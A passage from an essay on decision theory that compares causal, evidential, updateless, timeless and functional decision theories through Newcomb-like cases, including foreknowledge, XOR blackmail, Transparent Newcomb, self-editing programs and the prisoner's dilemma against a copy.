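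Hitchcock also applied his method to time travel. In a story by Andy Egan, an agent has a time machine and knows that the Library of Alexandria burned down. She can send fire engines back to save the whole library, or go back herself and steal one book before the fire. Egan thinks she should steal the book. In Hitchcock's model, no books, one book or all the books survive, and her knowledge of the fire rules out the last outcome. If she supposes that she sends the engines and then takes account of that knowledge, she expects them to fail, but the theft might still work.

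Gallow's objection to intervening first uses a case structured like the birthweight problem. Santa has left two presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle says that the present you choose will contain the toy. By Hitchcock's method, you are certain to have the toy if you put the sticker on your own present and certain not to if you put it on your sister's. But the sticker doesn't affect which present contains the toy. If your sister paid $90 to put it on hers, anyone who could see inside the presents would think she had wasted her money.

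Intuition doesn't always favour the causal theorist. Stern describes a burglar who will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random and break down its door if it is still standing. A resident's crystal ball shows her door broken the next morning. If she kicks it down herself, the broken door no longer suggests a burglary, and the probability of one falls to 1 in 1,000. Stern says a causal theorist should leave the door alone, but isn't sure this is right.

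A causal theorist who first updates on an oracle's prediction can still make good use of it. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and an oracle says that the coin will land tails. Some versions of CDT value the bet at $25 whatever the oracle says, because they use only the coin's 50 percent chance. Gallow agrees with critics that this is terrible advice. He proposes holding fixed every fact that doesn't depend causally on the choice, including how the coin lands, which makes the bet worth −$50.

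### Intervening on the evidence

Stern wants to keep Hitchcock's answer about the black lungs without advising the pregnant woman to smoke. He adds a second, imaginary intervention that makes the baby underweight, and the woman conditions on this intervention rather than on the low weight itself. The intervention cuts the arrows into the baby's weight from both smoking and the genetic condition, so the low weight is no longer evidence about either. The condition keeps its original probability of 10 percent whichever act she chooses. Smoking is worth −11 and refraining −10, so she should refrain.

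The procedure asks her to reason from something she has no grounds to believe, since the oracle said only that the baby would be underweight, and in the model nothing outside the graph could cause that. Stern accepts that she should condition her beliefs on what the oracle actually said. But he argues that a genuine choice must have no causes among the other variables and must also be independent of anything the agent already has evidence about. He calls this independence *evidential autonomy*. While deliberating, she should therefore ignore the possibility, however likely, that the baby will be underweight because of what she is about to do.

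Stern finds a similar idea in Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to any past event. Stern extends this to future events that the agent regards as settled. Chance Indifference would support the extension, because the oracle's news makes the options unequally likely. In the model above, the news raises the chance that the woman will smoke from 50 to 91 percent. Stern acknowledges that if CDT needs this departure from ordinary conditioning, that may be the start of a new argument against CDT.

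The procedure also has a more ordinary use. Suppose a medical test shows that a woman's lungs are already black, and she wants advice from a published statistical model whose only variable for her lungs describes their later state. She can enter "black" as an intervention, because the choice she is about to make didn't blacken them.

With real foreknowledge, the procedure can permit a bad choice. Gallow imagines someone choosing between $1 and $100 who learns from the oracle that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she treats this as the result of an outside intervention, she will conclude that she will be $100 richer whichever sum she takes, so the procedure permits her to take the $1. Stern replies that if she is certain the prophecy is true because of the choice she is now making, she has no genuine choice, so the norms of rationality don't apply and it doesn't matter what she does.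 This reply is consistent with his defence of the procedure but hard to accept, because she can take either sum and should take the $100.

### Price's challenge

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011) uses foreknowledge to expose a tension in David Lewis's views. Lewis held that our confidence in an event should normally match its objective chance, but that reliable information from the future overrides the chance. He also held that an agent should weight dependency hypotheses by their unconditional probabilities.

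Price imagines that God offers free bets on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Satan, who has a crystal ball, adds that the coin lands tails 99 percent of the time when you bet. Based on the coin's chances, betting on heads is better, with an expected value of $50 against $25 for tails. But if you use Satan's information, tails is the better bet, because its expected value is $49.50 and that of heads is only $1.

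If you have to bet, Lewis can recommend tails. But if you may also decline, Satan's news is about what happens if you bet, and Price argues that Lewis's formula then requires you to ignore it and bet on heads. It would be strange if a worthless third option reversed your choice between the other two. Lewis set foreknowledge aside, calling such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

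A causal theorist can answer this part of the challenge. Your unconditional probability of tails depends on how likely you think you are to bet, and it is 99 percent if you are sure you will take one of the free bets. Betting on tails is better whenever that probability is above two thirds. If the coin is fair when you don't bet, the probability is above two thirds as long as you are more than about 34 percent sure that you will bet. So CDT can recommend tails in both versions to anyone who is that confident of betting.

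Price's last version is harder to answer in this way. The coin now determines what is in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and the box contains $1,000,000 if the coin lands tails. According to the crystal ball, the coin lands tails for 99 percent of people who take one box and heads for 99 percent of people who take both. A causal theorist takes both, because the choice doesn't affect the coin, but Price would take one. He proposes that we understand causation in terms of evidence, so that an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert agent, deliberating about the act, would treat the act as evidence about the outcome. On this view CDT recommends one-boxing, both here and in the original Newcomb problem. Price relies on the tickle defence to avoid the conclusion that smokers can give themselves the lesion.

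Gallow replies that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, because the agent can control what she has reason to believe about the coin without controlling the coin, just as she can with the predictor's boxes. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, also hold that causal theorists can consistently keep taking both boxes when the information comes from the future. They think a two-boxer who misses the million and a one-boxer who leaves $1,000 behind may both look absurd, but that doesn't make either of them irrational.

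Price is right that news from the future should change what an agent believes about a coin, but a causal theorist can accept this and still deny that her choice influences the coin. Redefining causation would erase the distinction between having evidence about the coin and influencing it, but gives someone who thinks that distinction matters for choice no independent reason to abandon it.

### Evidential blackmail

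Misleading evidence can also come from a prediction of the choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if either of the following is true:

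- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The message explains this rule but doesn't reveal which of the two is true. Soares and Fallenstein called the problem evidential blackmail. The later name, XOR blackmail, appears in *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In logic, "XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true. Yudkowsky, who tells a version about termites in *termite dilemma*, objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender has no power over the bad event and threatens nothing.

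Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Under EDT it should pay, but under CDT it should refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

The researcher's rule makes a reputation for paying very expensive:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
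|---|---|---|---|
| Known payer | gets the message and pays $100 million | gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Known refuser | gets no message and loses nothing | gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Payers and refusers suffer scandals equally often. The payer loses an extra $99.6 million, and all it gets in return is that its messages arrive when there is no scandal.

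As in the birthweight problem, the evidence is a collider, but it has a different place in the graph:

scandal → message ← prediction ← source code → payment

The message is an effect of the prediction, which came before the payment, so the message isn't a descendant of the payment. The path from the payment to the scandal is a back-door path, so graph surgery cuts it, and CDT recommends refusing whether the agent updates or intervenes first. In the birthweight problem, the misleading path runs forwards from the act, so surgery on the act leaves it open.

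Stern has a case of the same kind without a predictor. On Muggsy's planet, one gene makes people short and inclined to smoke, and another makes them short and prone to lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short. If he doesn't smoke, the first gene becomes a less likely explanation of his height and the second a more likely one. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke, even though he dislikes it and smoking doesn't cause cancer there. Graph surgery is again enough to avoid the mistake.

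Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's version of the tickle defence doesn't help with evidential blackmail. It would help if the researcher relied only on an inclination that the agent could detect, but the researcher uses the agent's source code to predict its final decision. As long as the agent is unsure whether it will pay, it must be equally unsure what the researcher predicted, so paying still looks like good news.

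The defence would be easier if the researcher were slightly fallible. Paying costs two thirds as much as the scandal, so EDT recommends it only if the scandal is at least about 67 percentage points less likely given payment than given refusal. Scandals are so rare that even a few wrong predictions would account for many of the messages that refusers receive. If the researcher were right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there was a scandal, a refuser who got the message should put the probability of a scandal at only 28 percent. EDT would then recommend refusing too. The researcher needs an accuracy of about 99.8 percent to extract the money, compared with slightly more than 50 percent for Newcomb's predictor. The defence is harder in the termite version, because paying costs only $1,000 and the termites would cost $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying if termites are more than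 a tenth of a percentage point less likely given payment than given refusal.

The problem challenges evidential theorists in a way that Newcomb's problem doesn't. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because some rival theories also recommend taking one box. One of these is functional decision theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents as a solution to the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. Someone can therefore think that one-boxing is right and still reject EDT because it recommends paying the researcher.

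An evidential theorist can reply that the table counts agents who never receive the message. Among agents who receive it, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million. This is true, but when there is no scandal, the researcher sends the message only if the agent will predictably pay. An evidential theorist who could choose a response before any message arrived would agree that refusing is better, by $99.6 million. They favor paying afterward only because they condition on the message before choosing.

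## Choosing a disposition or a policy instead of an act

Someone who decides how to respond to the researcher before any message arrives is choosing a rule for responding to messages. The researcher's prediction depends on that rule but not on any later payment. A causal theorist can similarly perform graph surgery at an earlier node. The steps are the same, but an earlier node has more descendants, and the prediction may be one of them.

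### Acts and innards

Salamon (2009), in *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, compares agents that all use Pearl's surgery but apply it to different nodes. An "actions" agent sets the node for its act, so it is an ordinary causal decision theorist. An "innards" agent sets the node for the physical circuitry that turns what it senses into what it does. In Newcomb's problem, the innards take the place of the disposition:

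innards → act → payoff

innards → forecast → box → payoff

The predictor scans the agent's brain, so its forecast is a causal descendant of the circuitry there. Setting that circuitry to the one-boxing kind makes the opaque box very likely to be full. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing circuitry and $11,000 for two-boxing circuitry. These match the evidential theorist's figures, but here they follow from ordinary physical causes.

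The innards agent still differs from an evidential theorist, because it treats its innards as uncorrelated with everything they don't physically affect. If a lesion makes people love smoking by altering their innards, the surgery cuts the arrow from the lesion to the innards, and the innards agent smokes. A reader of Salamon's post suggested a case in which the predictor looks only at a coloured dot on each person's forehead, and a red dot always accompanies a mental dysfunction that makes people take one box. Choosing one box wouldn't change the dot, so the innards agent takes both boxes.

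The same is true of a predictor like Neal's, who goes by facts such as birthplace and height:

category → innards → act

category → forecast → box

Setting the innards doesn't change the category or the forecast, so an innards agent facing Neal's 77 percent predictor takes both boxes, while an evidential theorist takes one.

### Spohn's early decision

The causal theorist's objection to using the disposition as the action node applies to the innards too, because the predictor has already scanned them. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to answer this objection from within causal decision theory. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 and used to accept the usual explanation that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality. He came to find this explanation self-pitying and wrong.

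His argument separates an act from the decision that causes it. A decision, in his sense, is the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. He thinks the point is clearest in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this tonight, so it seems you can't form the intention.

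If you leave the decision until noon, it affects only whether you drink, and you should decide not to. But if you decide before midnight, the decision has two effects:

decision → scan → reward

decision → drinking → sickness

You should then decide to drink, because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink without further thought.

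Spohn proposes the same structure for Newcomb's problem, with the decision as a common cause of the act and the forecast. A decision to take one box then makes the million likely, and all the arrows are ordinary causal ones. Eells had drawn a different graph, in which some other factor influences both the decision and the forecast. The decision doesn't affect the forecast in that graph, so the agent should take both boxes.

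The same distinction applies to smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn says someone with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke.

Spohn's graph faces a version of the tickle defence. He assumes that the agent knows her own decision, and once she knows it, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast. He therefore removes the decision node before calculating expected utilities and replaces it with an arrow from the act to the forecast, even though the forecast comes first. He calls this a "shadow arrow" and says that it represents the missing common cause, not backwards causation. The calculation then gives the same answer as surgery on the decision node. That answer depends on the assumption that the predictor responded to the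 very decision she is now making.

This is hard to believe if she first heard of the boxes after the predictor had filled them. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, people can have a settled belief that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He grants that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different one. If the agent does that, her final decision comes after the forecast, and Spohn's graph doesn't describe her.

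The argument works better for the toxin puzzle, because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision. But it still works only for a person who can make tomorrow's choice today, and many people would find themselves choosing again at noon. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph.

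### Where each theory intervenes

We can classify decision theories by the nodes at which they intervene, and Newcomb-like problems by the causal structure that makes the act and the forecast match. The nodes so far form a chain:

category → innards → decision → act

The forecast can branch off from any of the first three nodes. If the predictor is accurate enough, a causal theorist takes one box exactly when the forecast is a descendant of the node she sets.

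| The predictor goes by | She sets her act | She sets her decision | She sets her innards |
|---|---|---|---|
| her category | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| her innards | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| her decision | both boxes | one box | one box |

A theorist may also count more than one of these nodes as relevant to rationality, but she then has to accept that the best innards can produce an act that is not the best.

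### Policy nodes

Words like "innards" and "disposition" leave it unclear what the agent sets. MacDermott and colleagues make this precise with *mechanised* causal graphs, in which each ordinary variable has an additional parent, called its *mechanism*, whose value determines how the variable responds to its other parents. In the barometer example, the barometer's condition was a mechanism because it determined how the needle responded to the pressure.

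The mechanism of an act is the agent's *policy*, the rule by which she turns observations into acts. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor makes its forecast depends on her policy, so the graph no longer needs a separate node for her disposition:

policy → act → payoff

policy → forecasting mechanism → forecast → payoff

An agent is *updateless* if she chooses a whole policy without first conditioning on what she has observed. Updateless CDT chooses the policy π with the highest value of

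E[U | do(policy = π)]

and updateless EDT chooses the one with the highest value of

E[U | policy = π]

These formulas replace the act in the ordinary ones with a policy and leave out the observations. In evidential blackmail, an agent using updateless EDT refuses to pay the researcher, because agents known to refuse lose far less on average.

Updateless CDT and updateless EDT can still disagree if something else influences the policy. Suppose birthplace influences people's policies and a predictor bases its prediction on birthplace. Having a one-boxing policy is then evidence that the box is full but does not cause it to be full, so updateless EDT recommends taking one box and updateless CDT recommends taking both. To collect data for updateless CDT, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people policies rather than acts. Sjölander intervenes even further upstream, on a variable for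 the decision theory a person follows, which education might set for a whole population.

Setting a policy node is different from setting a series of acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory (2015)* proves that a causal theorist gets the same values whether she intervenes on all her future acts at once or one at a time, since the later interventions give her no extra evidence. The interventions in the proof fix the acts that a policy would produce but don't change what a predictor examined beforehand, so the result doesn't imply that choosing a policy makes no difference under CDT. Updateless CDT changes the forecast because it sets a node that the forecast depends on.

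### When both boxes are transparent

In the ordinary Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing that bears on the forecast, so choosing a policy comes down to choosing one box or both. Observations matter in a variant that Gary Drescher described in 2006, now called Transparent Newcomb. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The graph, with the mechanism of the forecast left out, is:

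policy → forecast → box → act → payoff

policy → act

box → payoff

Under both CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes whatever she sees. If she sees the million, her observation blocks the back-door path through the forecast, so under either theory she should take the extra $1,000. If she sees that the box is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing.

An updateless agent compares four policies, because she can take one box or both in each of the two situations. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about what she would do if she saw a full box.

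| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | 99% | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | 1% | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take the $1,000 only when the million isn't there. On average, it pays 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while always taking both boxes pays 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential theorists usually get the million in the ordinary problem, but in this one they usually get only $1,000.

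A causal theorist needs both changes to the formula to get this result. If she made only one, taking both boxes would still be worth $1,000 more. If she chose a policy but still conditioned on seeing the million, she would compare only cases in which the box is full. If she ignored what she saw but set only her act, the surgery would not change what is in the box.

The predictor's rule needs careful wording, because if it simply forecast her act, some policies would make every forecast wrong, and the predictor could not be 99 percent accurate. Suppose her policy was to take both boxes if she saw the million and one box if she didn't. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it would fill the box, and she would take both. If it forecast two-boxing, it would leave the box empty, and she would take one.

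MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal graph can't represent this version. The forecast would have to depend on the act, while the act depends on the forecast through what she sees:

act → forecast → box → act

This is a loop, which the graphs don't allow. Reading the first arrow as only a correlation doesn't solve the problem, because her policy is also inconsistent with the 99 percent correlation. In 2010 Christopher Meacham avoided the problem by stipulating that agents can't have such policies.

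No loop arises if the predictor forecasts the contrary agent's policy, or just the part that covers what she would do on seeing a full box. Her policy comes before both the forecast and the act, so any link between policy and forecast is compatible with any response to what she sees. She would take both boxes if she saw the million. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct, because it was about what she would have done if the box had been full.

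### Parfit's hitchhiker and precommitment

Many people think it would be absurd to leave $1,000 behind when they can see a million dollars next to it. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a problem from Derek Parfit that has the same structure but tends to get the opposite reaction. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

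Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under CDT she should not pay. The same is true under EDT, because she already knows that she has been rescued, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. If she follows either theory and knows how she will choose, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

If the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, a hitchhiker who would pay loses on average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who wouldn't pay loses on average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as the difference between the best policy and always taking both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, where seeing the full box corresponds to arriving safely in the city.

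Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because death in the desert is vivid, or because it seems wrong to cheat someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems right, but it also weakens the hitchhiker case as an argument for choosing policies. A causal theorist can agree that the hitchhiker ought to pay, but for a moral reason that the stated payoffs leave out.

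A stronger case starts from precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance:

1. If followers of CDT or EDT knew beforehand that they would face Transparent Newcomb, they would bind themselves to take one box on seeing the million.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so.
3. So it is rational to take one box on seeing the million.

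The first premise is secure, because a causal theorist who binds herself before the forecast raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. She should therefore be willing to pay almost a million dollars for the chance to do so. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment (2020)* discusses the odd fact that the hitchhiker would be better off with fewer options. An agent can normally ignore a bad option, but the hitchhiker knows that she would take it. An agent who acts on the best policy gets the benefit of a commitment without needing a chance to make one.

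Yudkowsky and Soares also use precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Before the predictor made its forecast, a causal theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box. She would decline to bind herself not to smoke, because doing so wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. A causal theorist can therefore choose policies for their effects rather than for the good news they would give her.

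According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential theorist in Transparent Newcomb would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full. It is strange for a rational agent to pay to avoid free, accurate information, and updateless agents never need to.

### The objection from the full box

The second premise of the precommitment argument is much easier to reject. Binding herself beforehand causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, but taking one box afterwards only costs her $1,000. This difference remains even if she behaves "predictably". Her behaviour was predictable because of the state she was in when the predictor examined her, and her choice now can't change that state.

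The objection is stronger here than in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Nozick had to imagine a friend who could see into the opaque box, but in Transparent Newcomb the agent can see the million for herself. Nobody can take it away, and she knows taking both boxes will leave her $1,000 richer than taking one.

A causal theorist can say all this and still think that the one-boxing policy is the best one to have. The forum post *Why one-box?* gives a reply of this kind on behalf of two-boxers, who can agree that rationality is about ending up with the most utility but distinguish the best theory to follow from the best decision to make. On this view, someone who drinks the toxin or leaves the $1,000 behind has a profitable disposition that leads her to act irrationally.

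Yudkowsky and Soares answer that in 99 cases out of 100, a person inclined to take both boxes will find the second box empty. This is a good reason to want a different inclination before the forecast is made, but someone who is looking at the million knows she isn't in one of those 99 cases.

To recommend one box at that point, a defender of updateless choice has to say that she should keep judging her options as she would have before she looked. A policy of taking both boxes costs her $979,010 on average from that earlier standpoint, but taking both gains her $1,000 from her present one. Both calculations are correct, so they can't show which standpoint she should choose from. The precommitment argument doesn't show it either, because its second premise assumes that the earlier standpoint is the right one.

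### Agents that rewrite themselves

A computer program might be able to choose a policy by editing its own code. Soares and Fallenstein ask what a program that follows CDT would turn itself into. One of their examples reuses the stock-trading program and the researcher from evidential blackmail. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the program and the researcher at least $150 million each. The program can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million within a day of its release. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the program is very likely to pay.

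Once the virus is out, a CDT program pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program had a policy of refusing, the researcher would never release the virus. Under CDT, a program about to lose control of its source code should therefore first edit itself to refuse. A human engineer who followed CDT would also build it to refuse. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, similarly holds that on a large class of problems, causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate the kind of agent he proposes if they could.

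Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because they expect the correct theory of choice to recommend its own use. CDT recommends that an agent stop using it for future predictions but keep using it for predictions already made. The philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT is inconsistent over time in this way, and hold that the inconsistency is rational. Their position is reasonable because the agent can influence a prediction before it is made but not afterwards, so a theory based on causal influence should give different advice at the two times.

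The self-editing program remains vulnerable to anyone who copied its code earlier. Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT program that edits itself at a certain time will adopt whatever rule has the best causal consequences from that time on. It will do well against predictions that depend on the edited code, but badly against predictions based on the original. They call their example retro blackmail. The researcher already has the original code, and the program then gets a chance to edit itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus:

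original code → forecast → virus

original code → edit → response to the virus

The forecast isn't a descendant of the edit, so under CDT the edit can't prevent the virus. If the program is certain that the researcher has forecast payment, it expects the virus whatever it does. An edit that made it refuse would then raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid being edited. Yet if the program's original code were such that it would make the edit, the researcher would have foreseen a refusal and not released the virus.

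Updateless CDT still pays in retro blackmail because the researcher's prediction depends on the program's old code, not on the policy the program sets now. To refuse, the program would have to treat its own reasoning and the researcher's prediction of it as depending on the same output, as functional decision theory does.

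## Copies of the agent and nodes for the output of a computation

In retro blackmail, the researcher's forecast matches the program's decision because both come from working out what the same code does. The simplest case of this kind has no predictor, only two copies of one agent, which choose separately.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the agent plays against an identical copy of herself, and each of them cares only about her own payoff. The agent's payoffs are:

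| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| She defects | 3 | 1 |

For CDT, let p be her probability that the copy cooperates. Her choice has no effect on the copy's, so she uses the same p for both acts:

- cooperating: 2p
- defecting: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever p is. The copy reasons the same way, so the agent and the copy both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

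For EDT, let q be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as she does:

- cooperating: 2q
- defecting: q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

She should cooperate if q is above 0.75. If the copy is certain to match her, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem in another form. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each. If only one player defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does, and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the agent likewise gains $1,000 by taking the transparent box, and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expected her to leave it. Lewis also pointed out that nobody has to make a forecast.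 The problem only needs a process that the agent can't influence but that tends to match her choice, such as a copy of her deciding in another room.

The payoffs in the table divide in the same way, into 1 for defecting and 2 for the copy's cooperation. This matches a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box can hold only twice as much as the transparent one, so EDT recommends cooperating only if the copy is more than 75 percent likely to match the agent's choice, rather than 50.05 percent. Some prisoner's dilemmas can't be divided this way, because the gain from confessing depends on what the other prisoner does. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz describes two prisoners who serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing therefore saves one year if the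 other prisoner is silent and five if she confesses. The theories still conflict, because CDT recommends confessing, while EDT recommends silence if the prisoners are more than about 71 percent likely to match.

Lewis favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he thought the prisoner should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who favors taking one box can use the equivalence between the two problems to argue for cooperating.

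Many people find it obvious that two copies should cooperate, but this may be because people usually care about each other. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist who cares about her copy as much as herself has no reason to defect. She would add the two payoffs together, so in the game above, cooperating would give a total of 4 instead of 3 if the copy cooperated, and 3 instead of 2 if the copy defected. The game therefore tests the theories only if both players are selfish.

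### Physical and logical graphs

MacDermott and colleagues make the two players programs with identical source code. The code compiles into the same policy for both, and the agent can find out what that policy does only by making her decision. An ordinary causal graph of the game is:

source code → her policy → her act → payoff

source code → copy's policy → copy's act → payoff

The source code is a common cause of the agent's act and her copy's act. EDT recommends cooperating because of the back-door path that runs from her act up to the code and down to the copy's act. Surgery on her act cuts this path at the arrow from her policy to her act, and surgery on her policy cuts it one step earlier, at the arrow from the code to her policy. Updateless CDT therefore still defects against a copy, which never examines her. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor does examine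 her policy, which makes the forecast a descendant of that policy.

MacDermott and colleagues also draw a second graph, in which her policy is an ancestor of the copy's:

her policy → her act → payoff

her policy → copy's policy → copy's act → payoff

The graphs differ in what it means to set her policy. In the first, setting it changes the compiled program on her own machine but not the one on the copy's machine. In the second, setting it changes what the source code compiles into on any machine. This also changes the copy's policy, so setting her policy to cooperation is worth 2 and setting it to defection is worth 1. MacDermott and colleagues call the second graph a *logical-causal* model because the intervention changes a fact about the program rather than the state of one machine.

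Both graphs predict that the two programs will behave alike, so we cannot tell from any record of their behaviour which graph to use. The second graph also depends on who draws it. The copy could put its own policy at the top, with an arrow to the other player's. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they model the game from one agent's point of view. Yudkowsky had earlier avoided the problem by adding a node that belongs to neither player.

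### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (TDT) began in forum posts in 2009. His argument for the extra node, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), starts with two envelopes that contain copies of the same letter, one sent to Mars and the other to Venus. Someone who hasn't read the letter can learn what the Venus envelope contains by opening the one on Mars, because the letter is a common cause of the contents of both. If she had read the letter before it was copied, she would learn nothing new from opening the envelope, because she would already have conditioned on the common cause.

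Now suppose that two calculators go to Mars and Venus instead, each set to work out 123 × 456. She inspects every part of both before they leave Earth, but doesn't do the multiplication herself. If the calculator on Mars then shows 56,088, she should expect the one on Venus to show 56,088 too. But she has already observed all their common physical causes, so by the causal Markov condition the two displays should be independent. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph lacks a common cause, and that the missing node is the result of the calculation:

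Mars display ← result of 123 × 456 → Venus display

A *logical node* is a variable for the output of a computation. In many ways it works like an ordinary hidden cause. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines three calculators with slightly unreliable transistors. If two showed 56,088 and one showed 56,086, we would treat the displays as imperfect readings of a single result, as we would with three barometers measuring one pressure.

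The calculator example shows that someone who hasn't done the multiplication needs an extra node to account for her own beliefs, but it doesn't show that she can intervene on that node. Uncertainty about which of Stern's two meteorologists is right also creates a correlation that an extra node would explain, but nobody can choose which meteorologist is right. TDT must therefore also assume that an agent may treat her choice as setting the output of her own reasoning. This is more plausible than assuming that she can choose which meteorologist is right, because the output is whatever her deliberation arrives at.

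Given that assumption, the agent decides as follows:

1. Add a node for the output of her decision procedure.
2. Draw arrows from it to every physical system that runs the procedure or predicts its output. These include her own act, a copy's act and a predictor's forecast.
3. Perform graph surgery on the node for each of her options, and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky's formula for the value of an option A is

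Σ P(this computation yields A □→ O) × U(O)

where O runs over the outcomes and the probability comes from surgery on the output node. Before the surgery, the agent conditions on the starting state of her reasoning, including her beliefs and desires. This screens off her genes and upbringing, much as in the tickle defence.

The surgery also prevents a mistake that a self-aware agent could make. Suppose she knows that she always chooses the best option, and has worked out that option 7 is worth 7. Without surgery, if she supposes that she chooses option 6, she could infer that it is worth at least 7, although it is worth only 6. Surgery cuts the output off from the values that would normally determine it, so supposing that she chooses option 6 gives her no new evidence about its value.

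For the game against a copy, the graph is:

output → her act → payoff

output → copy's act → payoff

Setting the output to "cooperate" changes both acts, so she compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The copy can use the same graph.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps this procedure and gives it a formula much like CDT's E[U | do(A = a), observations]. A functional decision theorist chooses the act a with the highest value of

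E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The node FDT(P, G, x) represents the output of her procedure given her probabilities P, her graph G and her observations x. The formula looks circular, because P and G describe a world that contains a calculation using P and G. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she only needs a name for the output, not its value in advance. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that refer to themselves in this way.

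The agent's observations now determine which node she sets, and they no longer appear after the conditioning bar. An agent who sees a million dollars in a transparent box sets the node for her output on seeing a full box, but she doesn't assume that the box would be full whatever that output was.

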